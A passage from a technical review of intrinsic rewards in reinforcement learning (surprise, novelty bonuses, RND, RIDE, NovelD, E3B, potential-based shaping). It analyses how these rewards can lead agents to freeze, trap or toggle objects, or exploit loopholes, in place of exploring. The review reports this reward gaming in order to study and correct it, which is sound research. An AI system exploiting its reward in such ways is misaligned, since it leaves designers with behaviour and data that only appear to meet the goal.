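where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. Suppose an object on a long line moves one cell left or right at random. The best prediction is that it stays where it is, so the squared error is always 1, and an accurate estimate of the variance is also 1. The agent then earns 1 − λ per step for watching. For a frozen object, both terms are 0. With λ = 0.5, watching earns 0.5 per step and the attraction to noise remains. With λ = 1.5, watching costs 0.5 per step and the agent does better by freezing the object. Even with λ = 1, the same thing happens if the network overestimates the variance.

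For an agent rewarded for state information gain, the effect of an uncertainty penalty depends on which uncertainty it applies to. A penalty on B_t, the uncertainty left after looking, is zero while the object is in view. A penalty on U_t, the uncertainty before looking, cancels the reward for watching when its weight is 1 and favours freezing the object when its weight is higher.

In the closest experimental test, Rhinehart and colleagues compared state information gain alone with the sum of information gain and niche creation. Adding niche creation led agents to stop or trap more objects in both versions of TwoRoom and in the box room, but not in Doom, so three of the four results fit the inference. However, niche creation also penalises predictable movement, so it is stronger than a penalty on noise. The researchers added it to help agents gain control, not to stop them being attracted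 to noise.

Model information gain and learning progress contain no penalty of this kind. Once the agent has learned the rule of motion, both rewards are about zero whether it watches or freezes the object, so a small additional term can decide between the two. If a designer adds niche creation to model information gain with a weight of only 0.01, an agent watching the ring loses about 0.03 bits per step in the long run. In the example with the unknown probability, the next move yields less information gain than that after about 22 moves. From then on, the agent has an incentive to freeze the object, although it still has something to learn.

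Learning progress may have a bias of its own, because Hou and colleagues measure error on a logarithmic scale. Reducing the error from 0.001 to 0.0001 earns as much reward as reducing it from 1 to 0.1. Noise limits how far the error can fall for a randomly moving object but not for a frozen one, so an agent could keep earning reward for ever smaller improvements in predicting a still image. The digit test is some evidence against this. The picture followed by its own copy is in effect a frozen scene, and the reward for it faded as quickly as the reward for the random digits, presumably because the network had become as accurate as it could.

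### What freezing does to the training data

A world model learns from the steps the agent records. If the agent freezes the box at step 20 of every 150-step episode, it needs 500 episodes to collect 10,000 steps of free motion, compared with 67 if it never interferes.

The model's average error can hide this shortage, because a model that always predicts that the box will stay where it is would be right in 87% of the recorded steps without having learned anything about motion. The remaining examples are also biased, since they all come from the beginning of an episode. If the box rarely reaches a far wall within 20 steps, the data include few bounces there. Trapping biases the data differently, producing many bounces over short distances but no long flights across the room.

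Rhinehart and colleagues' exploration policy, which supplies half of the episodes, can make up for some of the loss. If that policy never froze the box, 57% of all steps would show free motion, even with a control policy that always froze it at step 20. If the model has seen little free motion, the ensemble's predictions of it are also likely to differ, so the exploration policy earns more reward for finding moving objects in the next episode. This works only if the world resets. In Haber and colleagues' simulated playroom, the scene reset only after 8,192 to 32,768 steps, so an agent with a tag action could have lost thousands of steps of motion by using it once.

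Haber and colleagues measured how the mix of data affects a model, though they didn't study freezing. They placed an agent in a room with an object that it could push and turn from up to two metres away, and compared random behaviour with two kinds of curious behaviour. All three models learned to infer the agent's actions from images. They were tested on examples from separate random runs, chosen so that an object was within reach.

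| Behaviour during training | Steps with an object in view and within reach | Accuracy on pushing forces | Accuracy on turning forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Curious, prediction error in learned features | 12.8% | 45.1% | 43.2% |
| Curious, error in inferring actions | 61.1% | 51.1% | 43.2% |

Agents with more experience of objects were more accurate, and the curious agents remained almost as good as the random one at inferring their own movements when no object was within reach. About 150 times as many steps with an object raised accuracy by only 9 percentage points on pushing forces and 2 on turning forces, so a model might learn a fair amount about motion from the few steps before the agent freezes the box. However, the random agent's data mostly lacked objects within reach, whereas a freezing agent's data would also contain many examples of a box that doesn't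 move. If the model cannot tell frozen boxes from free ones, those examples could teach it to expect a free box to stay put.

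## Novelty bonuses and the incentive to hold the world in a rare state

A designer who wants more varied training data can give the agent a novelty bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen. However, the agent can sometimes earn a larger bonus by bringing a moving object to a rare position and keeping it there than by letting it move.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus uses a table of visit counts. On its n-th visit to a state, the agent receives 1/√n, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain that statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate.

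Counting fails with camera images because the same image hardly ever occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use pseudo-counts, which come from a density model of the images. The software records the probability ρ that the model gives to the current image, trains the model on that image once, and records the new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the pseudo-count is 1, as if the image had appeared once before. If it rises only to 0.2574, the pseudo-count is about 25. An agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned within 50 million frames to reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Most earlier agents scored close to zero in that game. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extends the method to density models built from neural networks.

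These density models ignore the order in which states occur. The counts can be the same whether an object moves through eight positions on its own or the agent holds it in each position in turn, although only the unassisted movement shows how the object moves.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced counting with a prediction problem. In random network distillation (RND), a fixed network f with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the squared error,

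‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The second network's error is low for images similar to those it has trained on. The correct answer depends only on the current image, so an object's random movement doesn't keep the error high as it does when a network predicts the next image.

RND updates the bonus only between batches. The agent plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each before the second network trains on what the agent saw, so the same image always earns the same bonus within a batch. An episode can last 4,500 steps, or about 35 batches, so the bonus for a held state falls in stages during a long episode. With a table of counts, the software can lower the bonus after every step.

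### Holding a new position

The timing of the updates strongly affects the incentive to hold an object still. The following figures come from an idealised calculation, not an experiment. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and the agent can hold an object in any of eight positions. One position is new, and each of the others has been visited 99 times. The agent can either hold the object in the new position throughout or hold it in each position for 10 steps. Moving it takes no time.

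| How the agent earns the bonus | Holding the new position | Visiting all eight equally |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, with counts fixed during the episode | 80 | 17 |
| At every step, with counts updated each time | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| As in the first row, but divided by the square root of the visits this episode | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Only on the first visit in each episode | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With fixed counts, every step in the new position earns 1 and every step elsewhere earns 0.1. Updating the counts at each step reduces the advantage of holding but doesn't remove it. The 80th step in the new position still earns 0.11, so no other use of the 80 steps earns more.

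A bonus for being in a state rewards the agent for staying there as long as the bonus remains higher than it would be elsewhere. A first-visit bonus gives no reward for staying, because it is paid only once per episode, when the agent first reaches the state.

In a longer episode, updating the counts at each step is also enough to reverse the order. Visiting all positions equally overtakes holding after about 250 steps, and over 800 steps it earns 77 compared with 55. An agent that can release the object earns even more by holding it in the new position for about 100 steps and then moving on. If the only way to keep it there is to freeze it permanently, the agent gives up the later rewards, so this bonus discourages freezing in long episodes but not in short ones.

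With fixed counts, the agent earns the most reward by holding the new position for the first two episodes, which brings it to 160 visits. In each later episode, it can hold a different one of the other positions without losing reward. After nine episodes, every position has between 160 and 179 visits. The agent may never have let the object move freely, even though these counts look like thorough exploration.

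### When a moving object earns more

Novelty bonuses can also discourage freezing, because a moving object supplies new states without any effort from the agent. If all eight positions are new and the counts update at each step, the agent earns 40 over 80 steps when the object visits each position equally often, and 16.5 when the agent holds it in one position. If the next visit to each position would be its 100th, the agent earns 7.8 with equal visits and 6.8 by holding the object. The agent has an incentive to hold an object when one position is much rarer than the others, such as a corner that the object seldom reaches by itself.

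Movement is more valuable when there are several objects. Two objects on separate eight-cell rings can form 64 combinations of positions, but freezing one leaves only 8 for the rest of the episode.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues noticed that their agent often stayed near moving hazards once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In one episode they plotted, the bonus also spiked each time the agent narrowly escaped an enemy. This fits the idea that novelty bonuses give an agent a reason to keep moving objects around. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise maximiser, which avoided catching butterflies, fits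 it too. But the observations about the skull are informal, and Burda and colleagues' agent was also trained on the game's score.

The evidence that novelty bonuses lead agents to immobilise objects is weaker than the evidence that niche-based rewards do. No agent in the novelty experiments described here is reported to have done so, and Rhinehart and colleagues' comparison in TwoRoom, the box room and Doom did not include a novelty bonus. The incentive to hold a rare state follows from the formulas, but an agent would have to discover the state and learn to hold it before the bonus faded. A direct test would be to train RND agents in TwoRoom with different intervals between updates and count the particles they lock.

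### Rewarding change

Some later bonuses give an agent nothing for holding the whole scene still. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing what it observes:

‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_ep(s_{t+1}).

Here φ(s) is a list of learned features of state s, and N_ep counts visits to a state within the current episode. Like those in Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, the features help infer the agent's action, so they need not represent things the agent cannot influence.

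The table shows the average bonus for different actions in a maze of seven rooms. RIDE and RND use different scales, so the bonuses are comparable only within each row.

| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

RIDE gave 2.7 times as much intrinsic reward for opening a door as for moving forward. The gap between actions on objects and other actions was smaller in a maze with keys, boxes and balls. There, the average reward was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or a ball, and 0.0003 for other actions.

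An agent rewarded for change can keep earning reward by opening and closing the same door. Raileanu and Rocktäschel saw a similar problem when they stopped dividing the reward by episodic state counts. The agent went back and forth between two states and visited at most 10 different states per episode, whereas the full method eventually visited about 100.

The division reduces the incentive to toggle an object but doesn't eliminate it. If each toggle of the door is worth 1 before the division, 80 toggles earn 80 without it and 22.5 with it. Based on the ratio in the table, moving forward through 80 new places would earn about 30, so the agent earns more by exploring in a large maze. In a small room with few new places, it could still earn more by toggling.

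Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested whether such an agent would chase moving objects by putting it in a grid with moving obstacles. It learned to reach the goal while avoiding them. However, the agent lost 1 point if it hit an obstacle, and the episode ended, so the task discouraged contact. The agent also had no way to freeze the obstacles. In the box room, tagging changes the box's colour, which could earn a RIDE agent a reward once. Whether the agent would lose any reward afterwards depends on how much of the box's motion the learned features represent.

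### Rewarding arrival

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, reward a rise in novelty, and only on the first visit to a state in each episode. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

max[novelty(s′) − α · novelty(s), 0],

where RND supplies the novelty and α is a weight. *BeBold* (2020), an earlier version of the method, expresses the same idea with visit counts: the agent earns the bonus when it steps from a well-explored state into a new one.

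With α = 1, an agent that stays in the same state earns nothing, because the state's novelty doesn't rise. But Zhang and colleagues got their best results with α = 0.5, where the agent would earn half the state's novelty for every step it stayed if the first-visit rule didn't prevent it. Performance fell when they removed the rule from NovelD and improved when they added it to RND.

In a toy environment with four corridors and no task reward, an agent with a count-based bonus made an average of 66,000 visits to one corridor and 8,000 to another. An agent with the count-based version of NovelD made between 25,000 and 29,000 visits to each. RND agents made about 70,000 visits to one corridor and about 200 to each of two others, though the numbers varied greatly between runs. Staying in one corridor while its bonus lasts is similar to holding an object in one position.

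In harder mazes, NovelD agents learned to move balls that blocked doors, although the task did not reward this. NovelD's bonus fades as states become familiar, whereas RIDE's stays positive as long as the agent can open doors or pick up keys.

The first-visit rule has two weaknesses with moving objects. First, it stops rewarding motion once the agent has seen the object in every position. An object that moves one cell left or right at random on the eight-cell ring takes 28 steps on average to visit all the cells. After that, the agent can freeze the object without losing any bonus in that episode.

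The other weakness is that a state usually includes the agent's own position. Suppose the agent freezes the object in the new position and then walks through 80 different places. Each combination of place and object position is new, so each step earns 1, for a total of 80. Suppose instead that the object keeps moving and spends 10 steps in each position, and that the agent is about to see each combination with a familiar position for the 100th time. The 10 steps with the object in the new position earn 1 each and the other 70 earn 0.1 each, for a total of 17. RND would probably shrink this difference, because its network would learn to recognise the object's new position from several viewpoints.

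Image noise causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues use a table to count visits to each exact pixel pattern, so a flickering screen could make a motionless scene look new at every step. They acknowledge that the table could cause difficulties in random environments but saw no clear problem in their tests.

### Episodic and lifetime counts

A lifetime bonus compares the current state with everything the agent has seen during training, whereas an episodic bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two in mazes with lava walls. The lifetime bonus was 1/√n, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a place in an episode. An episodic bonus of 1/√n did worse. The table shows the average task reward, where a score near 1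 means the agent usually reached the goal.

| Number of different mazes | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus failed when the maze changed often, because an agent learns little about a location in one maze from having visited the same location in another. The episodic bonus failed in a fixed maze with several dead ends, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.96. An agent that earns the same reward for any corridor has no reason to try a different one in the next episode. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two bonuses worked more reliably across both kinds of environment.

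The choice between a lifetime and an episodic bonus determines how long the agent has an incentive to leave a moving object alone. A lifetime bonus eventually becomes small for every position, so the agent then gains little from seeing the object move. An episodic bonus renews the reward at the start of each episode, even if the agent has already learned all it can about the motion.

Whether an agent benefits from freezing an object also depends on what the bonus counts. In the lava mazes, Henaff and colleagues counted only the agent's coordinates. With this bonus, an agent neither gains nor loses by freezing an object, unless the object blocks its way.

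### Bonuses in current use

These methods date from 2016 to 2023, but researchers still use several of them. Hou and colleagues included RND in their 2025 comparisons, alongside two newer episodic bonuses, EDT and EME. EDT rewards the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the episode's memory, so an agent that keeps the whole scene unchanged gets no reward after the first step. EME multiplies its reward by the distance between successive states, so its reward is also zero when nothing changes.

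*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses NovelD and E3B. E3B, a 2022 method, measures how much the current observation's features differ from those seen earlier in the episode. If each state has its own feature and the formula's stabilising constant is 1, the n-th visit to a state in an episode earns 1/n. In the example with eight positions, E3B would give 5.0 for holding one position and 23.4 for visiting all of them equally. It would give no extra reward for the position that is new to the agent, because it ignores earlier episodes.

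In one of their experiments, both bonuses counteracted the agent's tendency to stay still. The agent had to find an invisible path through a grid, and any step off the path sent it back to the start. When each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128 of a point, agents without a bonus ended up staying still and never succeeded. With either bonus, agents with memory succeeded in 13% to 59% of test episodes, depending on the type of memory.

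The bonuses did not always help. When the task already rewarded progress along the path, adding E3B lowered the success rate of one type of agent from 75% to 61%, while NovelD left it about the same at 78%. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither bonus guarantees that the best policy for the task stays the same.

The grid contained no moving objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether these bonuses would prevent freezing. Both bonuses depend only on the current observation, not on the agent's memory. An object out of view therefore adds no novelty whether it is moving or frozen, so an agent that intends to look elsewhere loses no bonus by freezing it first.

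## How to tell whether an agent explored or only stopped the object

A high intrinsic return doesn't show whether an agent learned how an object moves. Under niche creation, watching the box before freezing it lowers the later reward, even though it gives the agent more data on the box's motion. An agent that freezes the box early also scores better on the entropy of the box's positions. A designer who wants the agent to learn about the object therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the reward.

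### When one record can stand in for another

Viteri and colleagues propose a way to compare policies' records that doesn't depend on the reward. The test is whether a fixed procedure can turn one policy's record of actions and observations into the record another policy would have produced if it had run in the same world from the start. The procedure may use random draws, but it has to work in every possible world, and its input can't specify which world is real.

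Suppose a drawer contains either a red ball or a blue one. A procedure can, by deleting the colour, turn the record of an agent that opened the drawer into the record of an agent that left it closed. To do the reverse, it has to guess the colour, and it will be wrong half the time.

The deficiency is the error that remains when the best available procedure meets the world in which it does worst. In the drawer example, it is 0 in one direction and 1/2 in the other. In symbols, the deficiency from a record E to a target record T is

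δ(E, T) = inf_G sup_Q d(G(E_Q), T_Q).

Q is a possible world, E_Q and T_Q are the probability distributions of the two records in that world, and G is the conversion procedure. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For each procedure, "sup" is the largest distance across all possible worlds, and "inf" is the smallest of these worst-case distances across all procedures.

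One policy explores at least as well as another if, once it has collected enough data, it can simulate every finite record of the other as accurately as required. It explores strictly better if the other policy cannot do the same in return. For a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using the simulated record instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the deficiency.

### The alarm and the lively display

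The paper's main example combines the alarm, which may ring once or never, with the random display. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display responds to its button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. Either way, the agent notices if the alarm rings.

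A record from inspecting can be used to simulate a record from playing, by copying the alarm observations and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because, however long the agent plays, its record is the same whether the alarm never rings or rings only after the record ends. If the agent inspects with probability s, the deficiency of its record relative to inspecting is (1 − s)/2. For an agent that always plays, the deficiency is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

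Several rewards nevertheless make playing the best choice:

- **Count-based bonus.** Every best policy plays if the reward covers 64 steps or more. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the label for "no signal", so its bonus fades. The bounds in the proof imply that over 1,000 steps an inspecting agent earns at most about 65 and the best playing agent at least 85.
- **Surprise.** As noted earlier, playing is best at every discount factor below one. The random colour gives 1 bit of surprise each time the display changes, and a display that is off gives none.
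- **Empowerment.** The agent can control the digit on an active display, which gives 1 bit of empowerment on every other step. Every best policy plays, whether the designer discounts the reward or averages it over the long run.

Viteri and colleagues examine state-visitation entropy in a separate example with three states. A "test" action takes the agent to one of two end states, and which one it reaches reveals an unknown bit. A "random" action takes it to either end state with equal probability and reveals nothing. The agent can't leave an end state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visitation entropy is 1.37 bits for the random action and 0.47 bits for the test, so every policy that maximises entropy picks the random action. Rewarding low entropy instead would make the test the better choice. The paper does not discuss this reversal, but it follows from the formula and means that neither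 a wide nor a narrow spread of states is a reliable sign of learning.

A reward for distinguishable skills has a related weakness. *Diversity Is All You Need*, a method the paper also analyses, gives the agent a randomly chosen skill label and rewards it for reaching states that identify the label. In the paper's example, one action reveals an unknown bit but leads to the same state under either skill. Policies that maximise the reward can take that action under only one of the two skills, so they learn the bit at most half the time.

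### Rewards for changing beliefs

Rewards that measure how far a new observation moves the agent's beliefs about which world is real do better with the alarm. The paper compares four of them, and all four make inspecting the best choice at every discount factor below one.

They disagree when the agent can learn less in more steps. In another example, sixteen equally likely worlds differ in four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted rewards.

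| What the reward measures | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square root of probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for absolute changes in probability can earn more reward by learning in small steps. Each halving of the possibilities moves half of the total probability from the worlds it rules out to those that remain. The reward counts both the loss and the gain, so each halving earns 1 and three halvings earn 3. Learning everything at once moves 15/16 of the probability and earns 1.88. The agent therefore has an incentive to spread out its discoveries, even if it then misses one.

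Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, any strict improvement in exploration raises the undiscounted total of both rewards. The guarantee can fail with infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, where the undiscounted totals are the same for every policy. An agent that only listens becomes almost certain that a silent alarm will never ring, but it can never rule out a later ring.

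They also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing other policies' records. However, no algorithm can compute such a score accurately for every possible policy.

For a more practical comparison, they calculated the best policies in 22 sets of four or eight small simulated worlds. Six methods each chose a three-step policy, which gave six reference records per set. The methods then chose new policies with four or five steps. The table shows the number of sets in which the new record could reproduce all six references, each with an error of at most 0.02.

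| What the policy optimises | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Count-based bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |
| Average error in reproducing other records | 4 | 14 |
| Largest error in reproducing other records | 4 | 16 |

The count-based bonus did barely better than random actions. Optimising the reproduction error directly did best after five steps, but not after four. However, the researchers designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds, their approach tied with the Brier reward on five and lost on five. These results are therefore weak evidence for the new objectives.

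All these results come from calculating the best policies in specially constructed worlds, and a trained agent might never find those policies. None of the examples contains a moving object or a freezing action, and the paper does not analyse niche creation or IC2.

### Applying the criterion to a frozen box

The startup choice in the alarm example resembles freezing because it permanently removes a source of evidence. The following application to moving objects extends the criterion and is not a result from the paper.

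The deficiency for a frozen box depends on what the agent saw before freezing it. Suppose the agent knows that the box travels in one direction but not whether it will turn round after 30 steps. If the agent freezes the box at step 20, its record is the same whether or not the box would have turned, so the deficiency relative to watching for longer is 1/2. If it freezes the box just after step 31, it has already seen whether the box turned, so the deficiency is 0.

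When the object moves randomly, the deficiency falls gradually. Suppose the object on the eight-cell ring moves clockwise with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the agent knows what tagging does. The best procedure is to see which direction the object moved in more often, assume the probability that favours that direction, and simulate the rest of the motion. Compared with a very long record of watching, the error of this procedure is the probability that the object moved more often in the less likely direction.

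| Moves seen before freezing | Deficiency towards very long watching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Repeated episodes help in this case, because five episodes of 20 moves are as informative as one of 100 if the rule stays the same. They don't help with the box that may turn round after 30 steps, because an agent that always freezes it at step 20 never sees whether it turns. A designer should therefore check which kinds of motion are missing from the data, as well as how many steps of motion it contains.

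Trapping leaves a similar gap if two possible rules differ only in parts of the room that the trapped box never reaches.

An agent that doesn't already know what tagging does won't learn it unless it tags the box, but tagging may make it miss a later change in the box's behaviour. If the box can change its behaviour at any time, complete exploration is therefore impossible in a single run. Viteri and colleagues give a simpler case of the same conflict, in which the agent can read only one of two unknown bits. If it chooses between them at random with equal probability, its deficiency towards reading either bit is 1/4.

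### Scoring scripted behaviours before training

The criterion is hard to calculate for a large environment, but a designer can check a reward's incentives by calculating the return it would give a few scripted behaviours. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for published self-driving rewards, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the car that crashed a higher return.

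For a room with a moving object, the designer can write scripts that hide, watch, trap and freeze. The scripts can read the object's true position from the simulator, as Rhinehart and colleagues' oracle did, but the software should calculate the reward only from what the agent would see. Before looking at the scores, the designer should write down how the reward ought to rank the scripts. Watching should rank first if the goal is to learn about motion, but freezing may rank first if the goal is control.

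The check has to use the same episode length and discount factor as training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward and a discount factor together determine which behaviour ranks higher. In the invented example from the beginning, watching earns 0.5 per step, while freezing earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step. Over 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 39 for watching and 60 for freezing. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is 10 for watching and 7 for freezing, so watching ranks higher.

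The designer can also calculate how reliably an agent must catch the object before chasing it becomes worthwhile. The driving paper does this for risky behaviour by finding the probability of success at which

return of the safe option = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of failure.

Without discounting, watching returns 75, a successful chase returns 130 and a failed chase returns 0. Watching and chasing have equal expected returns when the probability of a catch is p = 0.58. An untrained agent that catches the object less often than this gets more reward by watching, but chasing becomes the better option once its success rate rises above that level. A short training run could therefore miss the problem.

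Many intrinsic rewards can give the same behaviour different values, because a belief-based reward depends on the learned model and a novelty bonus depends on earlier visits. The designer can begin with a model trained on data from the scripts, then repeat the check with models saved at different stages of training. For a novelty bonus, the check should also include cases where one position has been visited much less often than the others.

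Passing the check does not rule out other loopholes. In Doom, the niche creation agent turned back and forth over an area it had just cleared, which a designer might not have thought to script. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) suggests how many comparisons a general check may need. It measures how well a reward agrees with an AI model's preferences between examples of behaviour, and uses that agreement to predict which trained agents the same model will prefer. The predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Four scripts provide only six pairs, although carefully chosen pairs may reveal more than random ones.

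After training, the designer can extend the check to the agent's own behaviour. The driving paper suggests taking an episode with an unwanted action, changing it as little as possible to remove that action, and comparing the two returns. For an agent that tags the box, this means restarting the simulator just before the tag and handing control to a watching script. If the original episode has a higher return, the reward probably encouraged the tag.

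### Measuring interference and testing the model

Measures that track interference and visibility separately, such as the lock, visibility and entropy measures in the 2021 study, distinguish an agent that watches from one that freezes or hides. However, they don't show when the agent interfered. If two agents keep the box in view throughout a 150-step episode, but one freezes it at step 10 and the other at step 140, both will have the same final share of frozen boxes and the same share of time in view. Yet the second will have seen 14 times as much free motion. The designer should therefore also count the steps in which the object is both in view and free to move, and compare that count with a random policy's.

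A test of the model should use episodes in which nothing interferes with the object, because a model can predict the agent's own data well and still predict a free object badly. Suppose the agent freezes the ring object after 20 of 150 steps, and its model cannot tell a frozen object from a free one. The model learns to give a probability of 0.87 to the object staying put and 0.067 to each neighbouring cell. Its average surprise on the agent's own data is 0.70 bits per step, so it seems better than a perfect model of the free object, which averages 1 bit on data from watching. When both models predict an object that moves freely, the freezing agent's model has a surprise of 3.9 bits per step and the perfect model still has 1.

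If several policies supplied the training data, the designer also needs to know which policies' data the model learned about motion from. One way is to train a new model only on the controlling agent's episodes and compare it with a model trained on the same number of steps of only watching the object. The designer should also test both models on predicting where the object goes while it is out of view, since an agent that can always see the object may never need to remember how it moves.

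*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader model for such tests. An agent first explores a small grid world without a reward and can reset it any number of times. It then faces a scored problem in an altered version of that world. It may have to choose the correct hidden part of an image from six options, notice when a rule changes, or bring part of the grid into a required arrangement. The benchmark has 43 worlds and 129 problems.

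All three kinds of problem could be adapted to the box room. The agent could predict the box's position after several hidden steps, or report when the box starts to bounce differently. A planning test needs more care, because an agent told to bring the box to a corner could wait until the box happens to be there and then tag it. Disabling the tag action during the test would make the agent rely more on what it knows about free motion.

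Warrier and colleagues also found that people spent more of their exploration waiting than AI models did. Waiting and resetting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% for each of the five models, all from 2025. The researchers suggest that the models did not treat waiting as a way to gain information. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because the world kept moving when a person did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait. Waiting still matters for exploring moving objects, because an agent that never leaves an object alone cannot see what the object does by itself.

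A test based on later tasks should separate the agent's world model from its existing skills. To do this, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and stored experience but replaced the policy with an untrained one. In Craftax, the best agent then reached a score of 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The same procedure would stop a designer from mistaking skill at catching and freezing boxes for knowledge of how they move, as long as the new task requires the agent to handle a box it cannot freeze.

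## Changes to the reward that reduce the problem, and their limits

If tests show that a reward encourages freezing, the designer can change the formula, change what the agent can do, or use the reward for a narrower purpose. Most of the relevant research is on agents that have an outside task and get an intrinsic reward as a supplement. The agents in the box room had no outside task, so some of these changes would barely help them.

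### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task's own reward to guide learning. Extra rewards can distract the agent from the task, but there is one form that can't change which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that rates how desirable each state is, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

F_t = γφ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t),

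where γ is the discount factor. The discounted sum over an episode of T steps is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the sum is −φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

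Suppose φ is 1 while the box is frozen and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. An agent that freezes the box at step 20 gains 1 then, gets nothing on later steps, and loses 1 when the episode ends. A plain bonus of 1 for each step the box is frozen would have earned it 130. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, includes the general theorem and notes that intrinsic rewards may not have this form and can then change the best policy.

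An intrinsic reward also depends on more than the current state. Niche creation, for example, depends on every belief so far in the episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed PBIM, a method for converting such rewards, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a condition on the potential at the end of the episode that is sufficient to keep the best policies unchanged. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), PBIM in effect subtracts, at the last step, all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated.

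Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in a cliff-walking problem and in DoorKey, a small grid world from the MiniGrid collection where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. PBIM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. But the late subtraction can be very large. If a frozen box gives the agent a bonus of 1 per step for the last 130 steps of a 150-step episode and the discount factor is 0.99, the subtraction on the last step has to be about 267 to cancel the bonus. The agent has to learn that this subtraction results from something it did 130 steps earlier.

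### Potentials that last for the whole of training

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to the late subtraction for a different reason. What an agent learns in one episode is still useful after the episode ends, so a potential that measures knowledge should not return to zero. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed since training began. Without discounting, model information gain already has this form, because the potential is the agent's certainty about how the world works and the reward is each increase in that certainty.

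Their guarantee for ordinary training applies to potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Over an episode, the shaping rewards again reduce to a term that depends on the final potential. Such a potential can increase by more than any given small amount only a finite number of times. After the last such increase, no policy can gain more than that small amount from shaping, so the policy with the best total return is almost the best for the task.

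Lidayan and colleagues illustrated this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. The agent tried more levers than an agent without the bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. A bonus for varied recent choices made another agent keep switching between the rewarding lever and the rest, which lowered its real reward.

They also tested three ways of rewarding movement in Mountain Car:

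- Rewarding the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley helped it climb early in training, but later it avoided the goal and kept collecting the bonus.
- Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed this problem but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back.
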